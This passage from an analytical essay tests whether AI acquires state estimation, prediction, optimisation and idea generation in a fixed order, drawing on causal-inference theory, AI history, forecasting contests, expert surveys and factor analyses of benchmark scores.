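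Under the theorem, the agent's behaviour contains information about the world, but the agent needn't use that information to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state, provided that δ is less than one half. In that proof, however, an ideal agent makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random. The result also relies on goals that refer to the true state of the world. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent that observes nothing useful may be optimal while knowing nothing about the world.

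Real agents may also be too uneven to meet the assumptions. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent with no memory will fall short of any given standard of success on some long goal. They therefore check an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. An agent that reliably buys things online needs an accurate model of steps such as logging in, but it can be badly wrong about pages it never needs.

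Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with two older problems. In planning, you start with a world model and a goal and work out how to act. In inverse reinforcement learning, you start with a world model and an agent's behaviour and work out the agent's goal. Their method starts with goals and behaviour and works out the world model. With enough computing power, you can get good choices from good predictions, but their method shows that you can also do the reverse, so it is hard to say that prediction is the lower operation.

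### Pearl's three levels

Some accurate predictions don't help in choosing actions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of questions about causes. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) formalizes them.

| Level | Activity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Seeing | What does a symptom tell us about the disease? |
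| 2. Intervention | Doing | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? |
| 3. Counterfactual | Imagining | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

At level 1 we want P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where we see x. At level 2 we want P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if we make x happen.

The survival rate among people who happen to take a drug can be very different from the rate if everyone were given it. In an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. A system that chose treatments from these figures would give everyone the drug, and only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it. The figures are misleading because the doctors in the example prescribe the drug for a symptom that only people with a natural resistance to the disease can have. The drug helps those people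 and harms everyone else. A level 3 question is what share of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken the drug. The answer is about 2%, but no experiment could measure this directly, because it would require observing the same patients both with and without the drug.

Sometimes even unlimited observations can't reveal the effect of an action. Suppose there are two models of a treatment, both based on two fair coin tosses per patient. In model A, patients get the treatment if coin 1 is heads and recover if coin 2 is heads. In model B, patients get the treatment if the coins match. They recover if coin 1 is heads, treated or not, and the treatment would also cure anyone with tails on coin 1 and heads on coin 2.

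| Coins | A: treated / recovers | B: treated / recovers | A: recovers if we treat everyone | B: recovers if we treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, tails | No / no | Yes / no | No | No |
| Tails, heads | No / yes | No / no | Yes | Yes |
| Heads, tails | Yes / no | No / yes | No | Yes |
| Heads, heads | Yes / yes | Yes / yes | Yes | Yes |

We see who gets treated and who recovers, but not the coins. In both models, a quarter of patients fall into each of the four combinations of treatment and recovery, so the data look identical. But if we treat everyone, half of them recover in model A and three quarters in model B. The difference comes from the patients whose coins land tails then heads. Treatment would cure them in model B, but they never normally get it.

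The causal hierarchy theorem shows that this problem is nearly universal. Bareinboim and colleagues consider all models in which equations determine each variable from its causes and chance. If you pick one at random from any smooth probability distribution, the probability is zero that complete data from one level will answer every question at a higher level. More data of the same kind or a faster computer won't help, because the theorem already assumes the data are complete.

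The theorem is only about what follows from the data alone. Assumptions can make up for missing experiments. Suppose we know that the doctors in the drug example look only at the symptom, and that their decisions otherwise depend on chance. We can then compare patients who are alike in that respect. Among those who took the drug, everyone with the symptom survived, but only 1.6% of those without it did. About 24% of all patients have the symptom, so if everyone took the drug, the survival rate would be about

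0.24 × 100% + 0.76 × 1.6% ≈ 25%

This is the right answer, and we got it without a trial. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) develops general methods for determining when such assumptions are enough.

Pearl's levels also aren't cumulative for every pair of questions. Level 2 includes all of level 1 only if we count "do nothing" as an intervention. A hospital that ran a trial of the drug would learn the 25% and 40% figures, but it couldn't work out the 74% and 32% figures from them, because those also depend on how doctors prescribe. The hospital could therefore answer a level 2 question about the drug without being able to answer a level 1 question about it.

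### Systems trained on text

Pearl (2018) described seven tasks as impossible for systems that learn only associations. A language model trained on text might seem to be such a system, since it learns which words tend to follow which. Bareinboim and colleagues likewise match supervised and unsupervised learning with level 1 and reinforcement learning with level 2.

However, a model trained on text could answer causal questions without contradicting the theorem. The associations it learns are between words, and many of those words describe experiments. "Patients randomly assigned to the drug did worse" is level 2 information about the drug, even for someone who has only read it. Text also contains useful assumptions, for example about how doctors decide what to prescribe. Most people know, without having run a trial, that aspirin cures headaches, and a language model can learn this from books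 too.

The theorem does matter for questions that no existing text can settle. If nobody has run a trial of a new treatment and nobody knows how doctors choose who gets it, an AI model given every patient record still can't determine whether the world is like model A or model B. Making the AI model bigger won't change that, because somebody has to run an experiment or find a justified assumption. An AI agent with access to a laboratory could do this, and reinforcement learning already lets models learn from the results of their own actions. How well today's AI models reason about causes is a separate question, which only tests can answer.

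### Optimising without a separate step for prediction

The drug example partly supports Powell's separation of learning from optimisation, since a system can fit the data perfectly and still recommend a terrible policy. But some methods choose actions without a world model, and others treat choosing an action as a prediction problem.

Model-free reinforcement learning can find a good rule for the tiger game without estimating where the tiger is or how accurate the agent's hearing is. Suppose an agent plays the game many thousands of times and tries different rules. If it opens a door as soon as it has heard one more sound from one side than from the other, it averages −3.75 points per move. With a lead of two sounds it averages +1.08, and with a lead of three +0.98. An agent that keeps whichever rule earns the most will settle on a lead of two, the same rule that Kaelbling and colleagues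 derived from beliefs. An observer who knew the rewards could still infer from the agent's choice that its hearing was fairly good, much as Richens and colleagues recover probabilities from behaviour.

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains how to treat choosing an action as inference. We assume that the agent has succeeded, then infer which actions probably led to that success. If two actions were equally likely beforehand and have rewards r₁ and r₂, their probabilities are proportional to e^r₁ and e^r₂. Rewards of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%. With rewards of 20 and 10, the better action has a probability of more than 99.99%.

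This is equivalent to an optimisation problem with a slightly unusual objective:

max over π of E[ Σₜ (r(sₜ, aₜ) + H(π(· | sₜ))) ]

The policy π receives the usual reward r plus a bonus H equal to its entropy, which is larger when the policy spreads its choices more evenly. If the result of each action is certain, the optimisation and the inference are exactly the same problem.

Luck complicates this. In every round of the tiger game that earned the full 10 points, the agent opened a door without listening, because listening loses a point. Someone who inferred the best action from these rounds would open a door immediately, which loses 45 points on average. For worlds that involve chance, Levine uses a different method, called variational inference, which adjusts the agent's choices but not the odds of good luck. An agent also often has to learn how the world works while acting in it. *Making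 Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) proposes modifying Levine's approach to deal with this.

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) replace the search for the best action with sequence prediction. They train a model, similar in design to a language model, on recordings of past play that list situations, actions and the total reward still to come. To make it play, they enter the total reward they want, and it predicts the action that would come next in a recording with that total. The system never compares the available actions to pick the best, but on Atari video games and other tests it did at least as well as the leading model-free methods for learning from recordings.

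*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, identifies "trajectory stitching" as the central limitation of this approach. Suppose one driver takes 10 minutes to get from home to a bridge and then 40 minutes from the bridge to the airport. Another takes 30 minutes to reach the bridge and then 15 to reach the airport. The best route combines the two faster halves and takes 25 minutes. A planner that adds up times for each stretch of road will find it. A model trained only on the 50- and 45-minute trips might not, because no recording shows a 25-minute trip. Lucky recordings, such as those rounds of the tiger game, could also mislead it. Prediction can therefore achieve much of what optimisation does, but it isn't always a full substitute.

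More recent work combines the two operations in other ways. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes systems that predict future observations and actions together, which makes it harder to separate prediction from choosing. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains language models to predict how an agent's environment will respond, then tries both keeping the agent and the world model separate and combining them in one model.

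### Needing information and building systems

A machine can do a task using information it didn't produce. A program that schedules power plants needs a forecast of demand, but it can use one from a neural network or from an experienced employee with a spreadsheet. Engineers could therefore automate scheduling decades before forecasting. In the tiger game, a person can work out the rule and give the agent a counter. In both cases, the higher operation depends on the lower one, but AI can perform the higher one without having mastered the lower one.

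If an agent has to do everything itself, however, and succeeds over many steps and for a wide range of goals, Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that it has the information for prediction too. But it could have acquired both abilities in the same training run, so even then AI needn't have passed through an earlier stage at which it could predict but not optimise. Engineers can also start with the higher operation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes research on language-model agents as almost entirely about how they choose actions, and presents world models as the missing component.

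None of these proofs covers the step from optimisation to idea generation. The tiger game has three possible actions, Richens and colleagues assume a fixed, finite set of actions, and Pearl's levels take the variables as given. The claim that AI must learn to optimise before it can have new ideas needs a different argument, or evidence from what AI has done.

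## Whether AI acquired the operations in order

The order claim is about history, so we can test it by listing when AI first performed each operation. The dates depend on what counts as performing it, so the table below uses three thresholds. The first is met when a machine does the job at all, the second when a machine matches human experts in one domain, and the third when a single system matches experts across many domains, starting from a description of each problem in ordinary language.

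| Operation | First working system | Expert level in one domain | Expert level across many |
|---|---|---|---|
| State estimation | 1952: Audrey, a Bell Labs machine, recognises spoken digits | 2015: neural networks label ImageNet photographs | Not clearly reached |
| Prediction | 1950: the ENIAC computer calculates a weather forecast | 2003: a statistical model forecasts US Supreme Court rulings | 2026: bots match professional forecasters |
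| Optimisation | 1952: Arthur Samuel's checkers program | 1997: Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | Not clearly reached |
| Idea generation | 1976: Douglas Lenat's program AM | 2026: language models prove new theorems | Not clearly reached |

Several entries are debatable. ENIAC worked from the equations of physics, and few people would now call that AI. In 2015, neural networks made slightly fewer mistakes on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, than a person who had practised for the test. In the Supreme Court contest organised by Theodore Ruger and colleagues, a model fitted to past cases correctly predicted 75% of outcomes in the 2002–03 term, compared with 59% for legal experts.

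AM is the hardest to judge. Lenat gave it about a hundred elementary concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting variations on them. It arrived at the counting numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. These were all new to the program, though mathematicians already knew them. Lenat and John Seely Brown later attributed much of its success to the programming language Lisp, in which small changes to a program often happen to produce meaningful mathematics. Another candidate is Logic Theorist, which in 1956 found a shorter proof of a known theorem in logic. Idea generation comes last in the first column whichever program is used.

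### A rank correlation from four dates

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If d is the difference between an operation's place on the ladder and its place in history, and there are n operations, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

At the one-domain threshold, optimisation came first, then prediction, state estimation and idea generation. State estimation is first on the ladder but third in history, and optimisation is the other way round. The other two operations are where the ladder puts them. This gives

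ρ = 1 − 6(2² + 0² + 2² + 0²) / 60 = 0.2

This agreement is weak, and it depends heavily on which examples we choose. Denning and Lewis's article in American Scientist describes two older systems that could replace those in the table. AutoClass, which NASA researchers built in 1988, sorted 5,425 observations from an infrared telescope into classes. Its classification agreed with the astronomers' except in one case, which they took to be a discovery. XCON chose configurations for a company's computers, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year.

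EURISKO, Lenat's successor to AM, is an example of idea generation. In 1981 he used it to design a fleet for a tournament of the war game Traveller, and won with ships quite unlike those of the other players. Lenat gave the program about 40% of the credit and himself the rest.

| Example swapped in | Order in history | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| None | Optimisation, prediction, state estimation, ideas | 0.2 |
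| AutoClass for state estimation | State estimation, optimisation, prediction, ideas | 0.8 |
| AutoClass, plus XCON for optimisation | Optimisation, state estimation, prediction, ideas | 0.4 |
| A September 2026 forecasting contest for prediction | Optimisation, state estimation, ideas, prediction | 0.0 |
| EURISKO for idea generation | Ideas, optimisation, prediction, state estimation | −1.0 |

All of these swaps are defensible, though the EURISKO swap is the weakest because a fleet that obeys the rules of a game is arguably just a choice from a very large set. Someone could therefore choose swaps to confirm the ladder, with a result of 0.8, or to refute it, with a perfect reversal.

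The value of ρ also depends on the threshold. In the first column, state estimation and optimisation tie at 1952, and if they share a rank, ρ is about 0.63. The last column has only one date. If prediction did come first there, AI can no longer match the ladder perfectly at that threshold, and ρ will end up between −0.4 and 0.8, depending on the order in which the other three arrive.

Even a perfect match would be weak evidence. Four operations can come in only 24 orders, so a random order has about a 4% chance of matching exactly, and 11 of the 24 give a correlation of 0.2 or more. People who draw up ladders also already know most of the history. Powell wrote his in 2024, when computers had been playing chess well for decades but were not yet proving important new theorems. A ladder from 1960 would be a fairer test because it would predate most of that history.

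The history offers some support for putting idea generation after optimisation. Deep Blue came nearly thirty years before the theorems of 2026, and reasonable disagreement about either date would not close that gap. But this is one pair of operations out of six, and it compares a machine built for one game with models trained on a large share of everything people have written.

### Forecasting contests between people and bots

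The main evidence for when AI became able to predict events across many domains comes from contests run by Metaculus, a website where people forecast world events. Its seasonal Metaculus Cup is open to both people and AI systems. In September 2025, a system from the British startup Mantic came eighth, scoring over 80% of the top human forecasters' average on 60 questions, according to NDTV's *AI Beats Humans In Predicting Future At International Competition* (2025). Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI won for the first time a year later.

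De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives the standings on 20 August, before that Cup had ended. A bot called laertes led with about 661 points, the best human had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. He works with Preseen, whose system had come third in the spring, but he thinks these results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests. In a large field, the winner is likely to have been lucky as well as good.

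Metaculus runs a stricter comparison called FutureEval. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes the spring season. Ten professional forecasters and the bots answered the same 99 questions, on subjects such as elections, oil prices and space. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not get a bot onto the team. It then combined each team's forecasts into one. If a question resolves "yes", the bot team's score is

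100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots forecast a 60% probability and the professionals 70%, the bots would score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7) ≈ −15. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is equivalent to the professionals giving the right answer a 70% chance and the bots giving it 69.8%. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots' figure would have been about 57%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), which means that a gap at least that large would be very likely even if the teams were equally good.

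That doesn't prove that bots and professionals are equal. In the spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. The best individual professionals were also still ahead in the summer, when four of the ten beat every bot and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't help either, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

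Trends in the scores can also mislead badly. Anyone who extrapolated from the four seasons up to mid-2025 would have concluded that the professionals were widening their lead.

A different test gives a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. Good Judgment disputes the conclusion in *Not So Fast*. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is serious. It argues that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting to news. In its example, about the US Federal Reserve, the superforecasters hardly changed their forecast and were right.

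If the bots are mostly copying market prices, they are relying on the predictions of the people who trade in those markets. Good Judgment also cites the large margins by which professionals used to win on Metaculus, but those margins disappeared in 2026.

AI may match experts on ordinary questions without having mastered the kind of prediction that the ladder places just below optimisation. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI now equals or beats top humans on questions such as who will win the next election. He lists conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, as a remaining challenge. An optimiser needs conditional forecasts because it has to compare what would happen under each of its options. So the Cup is a poor test of the kind of prediction that optimisation requires.

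De Neufville's change of mind also fits poorly with the ladder. He used to doubt that language models were suited to forecasting, partly because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. He dropped that objection once they were solving important open problems in mathematics. He took success at the top of the ladder as a reason to expect success lower down.

### What AI researchers expected

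Large surveys of AI researchers provide another way to test whether AI progresses in a predictable order. Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do various tasks. Because the wording affects the answers, they asked some respondents how likely success was by a given year and others when it would reach a given probability.

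| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of machines beating people at every task | Even odds that every occupation can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The last two columns are hard to reconcile, because machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, yet the researchers put these events about 70 to 100 years apart. This suggests that few of them had a detailed model of how AI would develop. The predicted date for all tasks also moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT.

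The 2016 survey also asked about specific milestones, and enough time has passed to check some of its answers.

| Milestone | Forecast for even odds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Translate languages | 2024 | Roughly on time |
| Write a high-school essay | 2026 | Late 2022 |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Work in retail | 2031 | Not yet due |
| Write a bestseller | 2049 | Not yet due |
| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | Not yet due |
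| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | About 2060 | 2026 |

The researchers' predicted dates were close for translation, about four years too late for essays, and more than thirty years too late for theorems. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a mathematician at Anthropic posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, found while working with the company's model Claude.

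The researchers' intuition was much the same as the one behind a ladder that puts idea generation at the top. They expected machines to sell shoes and remove appendixes before doing original mathematics. General pessimism alone doesn't explain their mistake, because expecting every ability to arrive too late would still have left the order right.

They did better at forecasting near-term software. In 2023 they gave at least even odds that, by 2028, AI would be able to build a payment website from scratch, fine-tune a language model on its own, and write a song that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's. The first two are well within the range of work that OpenAI's research agents were doing in 2026. Forecasts seem more reliable for tasks that resemble what AI can already nearly do, as Erdil's argument about extrapolation suggests.

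### Moravec's paradox

A well-known observation from robotics, that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines and vice versa, would have given a better forecast. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could already play checkers or take intelligence tests at an adult level, while nobody could give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals that saw badly or moved clumsily tended to die young, so natural selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years. We use the results without noticing how much computation they involve. Abstract thought is perhaps 100,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to improve it. It feels difficult because we are not very good at it. It is therefore much easier for an engineer to match human performance at chess than at walking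 across a cluttered room.

Some dates in the table fit this. Samuel's program played checkers competently in 1952, and Deep Blue beat the world chess champion 18 years before neural networks could label photographs as well as people. GPT-4 had broad knowledge in 2023 but scored zero for vision and hearing on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. AI proved the theorems in 2026, when robots still had trouble with ordinary housework.

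Other cases don't fit this pattern. Computers matched people at labelling photographs years before they could write a decent essay or reason through a mathematics problem, although sight is far older than writing. Catching is also an old skill in animals, but engineers had built robot arms that could catch thrown balls by the early 2000s, because a ball's path follows simple physics.

The paradox may also come partly from the examples people choose. Telling a red light from a green one is easy for both people and machines, and negotiating a peace treaty is hard for both, but nobody calls either a paradox. To test Moravec's claim properly, researchers would need to sample tasks neutrally and check whether the ones that are easy for people are hard for machines.

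A rival explanation is that AI masters a task early when developers have plenty of data or an easy way to check answers. This often makes the same predictions as the evolutionary explanation. The internet is full of text but contains few recordings of what a hand feels as it picks up an egg, so both explanations predict that AI would learn to write before it learned to cook. To tell them apart, we need cases where their predictions differ.

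Labelling photographs relies on an ancient skill, but labelled data is plentiful, and AI learned to do it fairly early. No animal has long been deciding which research questions are worth pursuing, but there are few records of how people do it well and no quick way to check the answer, and OpenAI's agents still do very little of it. In both cases, the availability of data and the ease of checking answers explain the timing better than the skill's evolutionary age. Erdil's version of Moravec's paradox, which takes account of both data and evolution, handles these exceptions better than the original.

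Neither version ranks the four operations. Animals have relied on some forms of each operation for millions of years, while people invented other forms recently.

| Operation | Ancient form | Recent form |
|---|---|---|
| State estimation | Seeing where a cup is on a crowded table | Working out a grid's voltages from its meters |
| Prediction | Judging whether a branch will bear your weight | Forecasting an election |
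| Optimisation | Choosing a grip that won't spill the cup | Scheduling power plants |
| Idea generation | Improvising a way to reach fruit | Proving a new theorem |

Moravec's argument implies that AI should generally reach the right-hand column first. For example, power engineers formulated state estimation mathematically in 1969, long before any computer could reliably pick out a cup in an untidy kitchen. The argument also implies that a program that proves new theorems should arrive before a robot that can clear any table it is shown, a task that uses mostly the lower operations.

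## Whether abilities in current models group by operation

The dates in AI's history come from many separate machines, most of which did only one job. A current language model does thousands, so researchers can check which abilities tend to occur together. If a ladder's levels group abilities well, models that are good at one task on a level should usually be good at the others on that level. If the higher operations also depend on the lower ones, few models should do well at a higher operation and badly at a lower one.

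### How factor analysis works

Suppose a school tests all its pupils in algebra, geometry, French and Spanish. Pupils with high marks in algebra tend to have high marks in geometry, and the same is true of French and Spanish, but algebra marks predict French marks poorly. Factor analysis is a method for finding a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would produce this pattern. Here it would find two, but a researcher would have to look at which tests go with each factor and choose sensible names, such as "mathematics" and "languages".

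In studies of AI, models take the place of pupils. The method treats each score as a weighted sum of factors plus an error:

xᵢⱼ = Σₖ λⱼₖ Fᵢₖ + eᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is model i's score on task j, Fᵢₖ is how much of factor k the model has, and eᵢⱼ is whatever the factors don't explain. The weight λⱼₖ is called a loading. If two tasks depend only on the same factor, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, their scores will have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 across models. The factor explains 0.8² = 64% of the variation in scores on the first task.

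### Three factors in 29 models

Ryan Burnell, who later worked on Google DeepMind's ten faculties, led an early study of this kind. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56, so models that did well on one task tended to do well on others. Three factors explained about 82% of the variation in scores.

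| Factor | Typical task | Variation explained | Correlation with model size (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Summarise a news article | 33% | 0.70 |
| Language modelling | Predict the next word of a text | 31% | 0.49 |
| Reasoning | Solve mathematical word problems | 17% | 0.51 |

Language modelling is prediction in a narrow sense, but neither of the other two factors corresponds to a single operation. None of the 27 tasks asked a model to choose the best of several actions or to propose anything new, so the study could not have found a factor for optimisation or idea generation. Burnell and colleagues point out that the results depend on the choice of tasks, and that creative tasks were missing.

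Scores on tasks that involve the same operation were sometimes less closely correlated than scores on tasks that involve different ones. Deciding whether an online comment is toxic and deciding whether a film review is positive both involve working out a hidden property of a text, which is closest to state estimation. Yet scores on these two tasks had a correlation of only 0.17, while scores on the toxic comment task had a correlation of 0.89 with scores on mathematical word problems. The low correlation may be partly because most models could already classify film reviews, which would leave little variation to explain.

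The evidence for the three factors is also weaker than it looks from the 82%. With so few models, the measures of how well the factors fit the data were poor. The comparative fit index, for example, was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. A second method, better suited to small samples, produced much the same three factors, which lends them some support.

Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50). This is some evidence against the idea that reasoning is built on prediction. But a model that has learned to answer questions may predict ordinary web text less well without having lost what it knew.

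### Size as a hidden cause

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that when factor analysis is applied to language models, the largest factor may just be a stand-in for model size, because the models differ enormously in size and bigger ones do better at almost everything. Kearns makes this criticism of Burnell's study and of a similar one that Ilić and Gignac published in 2024. The same mistake could happen if a school tested pupils aged 6 to 16 together. Older pupils would do better on nearly every test, and a researcher who didn't know the pupils' ages might conclude that one powerful general ability was responsible.

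In Kearns's alternative, a model's size influences its abilities, which in turn influence its test scores, with some measurement error. This method fit a large set of public benchmark results better than ordinary factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared. Kearns's method also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting, and did so more accurately than a rival method based on size and performance.

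Larger models could be better at both prediction and reasoning because size improves each separately, so improvement in both doesn't show that reasoning depends on prediction or must come after it. If size does improve them separately, developers who build bigger models should expect several operations to improve at once, at different rates, rather than one after another.

Differences between the best models seem to follow subject matter more than operations. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and also calculates separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. In software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167. Astra's mathematics score was a record 170. A scale based on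 operations can't show this difference, because proving a theorem and fixing a program can both involve searching for something that passes a check.

A high overall score doesn't guarantee competence at a particular job either. Epoch AI tested six models, including the two at the top of its index, on real tasks from its own work. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

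### Eighteen scales of difficulty

Another weakness of factor analysis is that the factors can change whenever somebody adds new models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid this by rating the questions first. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, identifying relevant information, and understanding other minds, and gave each question a level from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more on every scale. For example, one puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. It might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

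GPT-4o rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. On a sample of them, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people agreed on. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 models and defined a model's ability on each scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. They measured each ability on questions where no other demand was higher, to keep other difficulties from interfering.

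An ability profile can explain why a model fails a particular question. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low, even though it exceeds the requirements on the other three.

To test how well the scales predict success, the researchers trained a simple program to estimate each model's chance of answering a question correctly from the question's ratings. The usual measure of such a program is AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher chance to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question the model got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

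| Questions to predict | AUROC from the demand scales |
|---|---|
| From the same tasks used in training | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 |
| From entirely new benchmarks | 0.75 |

A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions matched the ratings-based program on familiar tasks and did slightly worse on new ones, scoring 0.79. Training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model tested, compared with four seconds on a laptop chip for the ratings-based program.

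The success of these scales counts against ladders of operations. None of the 18 scales corresponds neatly to one of the four operations, and one question can make demands on many scales, so it has no single level. The scales also measure how difficult a question is, which a ladder does not.

The abilities formed some groups, but these reflected how developers had built the models. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding other minds improved most in models trained to work through a problem in steps. This training helped even a model with 7 billion parameters, but didn't give it the knowledge of a much larger one. However, the result for understanding other minds rests on only about 300 questions, and the study covered only text. The strongest model tested, OpenAI's o1, often succeeded even at level 5, so newer models would need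 harder questions.

### Skipping the basics

In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI models have the kind of knowledge children acquire early, for example that a hidden toy still exists. They tested 230 models that accept both images and text on 12 basic concepts from child psychology, using 11 different prompts for each model.

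The models did worse on the low-level abilities than on the high-level ones. Larger models were clearly better at the high-level abilities, but size helped less or not at all on the low-level ones. If the higher abilities depended on the basics, as they seem to in children, it is hard to see how they could improve so much while the basics did not. Li and colleagues also tested the models on controlled variations and concluded that larger models were relying on shortcuts rather than acquiring the basic knowledge. Someone could therefore still argue that the higher abilities depend on the basics, and that the high scores partly reflect shortcuts. That was a reasonable reply in 2024, but shortcuts are a much less plausible explanation when a model proves a new theorem and a computer verifies the proof.

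A study of office work seems to give a more orderly picture. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, had AI agents work in customer support for a simulated shop that sells computer parts. There were 150 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 completed the most, at 61%, while Amazon's Nova 1 Pro completed 4%. From the failures, the researchers derived five levels:

| Level | Ability | Example of a failure |
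|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool use | Entering "gold" as a customer's ID number when looking for gold-tier customers |
| 2 | Planning | Searching for orders by product name without first looking up the product's ID |
| 3 | Adaptability | Searching for "Vortex Labs", finding nothing, and not trying "VortexLabs" |
| 4 | Groundedness | Searching the orders for 2024 after being told that the year is 2025 |
| 5 | Common sense | Reading "my name under my account should be set to Sarah Kim" as a request to change the name |

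Weak models failed mostly at levels 1 and 2, and strong ones at levels 4 and 5. But part of this pattern would appear even if the abilities were unrelated, because an early mistake can ruin a task before the later abilities matter. Suppose each task requires all five abilities in turn, and a weak model has a 60% chance of succeeding at each. Then 43% of its failures will happen at the first ability and only 6% at the last. For a strong model with a 95% chance at each, the figures are 22% and 18%. The weak model appears to lack mainly the basic abilities, although it is equally good at all five.

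This can't explain why the strong models' failures were concentrated at the top, since the failures in the example are spread fairly evenly. Common sense was probably harder for the strong models than using tools, but it's unclear how much harder, because Ritchie and colleagues left counting the failures at each level to future work. They say that development is "not strictly linear", that the abilities can develop in parallel, and that even the best models sometimes make basic mistakes with tools. They recommend the levels mainly for diagnosing what a model needs to improve.

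The order of these levels also conflicts with a ladder of operations. Groundedness includes keeping track of how things are now, a form of state estimation, yet it is two levels above planning. An agent can sensibly plan a search for last month's orders but get the current year wrong.

### Humanity's First Exam

Recent models still make mistakes with simple perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. To pass a family, a model has to answer each variant correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

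In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of the question families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% of families. If Astra's errors were scattered at random, it would get all 16 answers needed to pass a family right only 0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70% of the time, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families. These look more like specific weaknesses than occasional slips, although the top models could solve every family at least some of the time.

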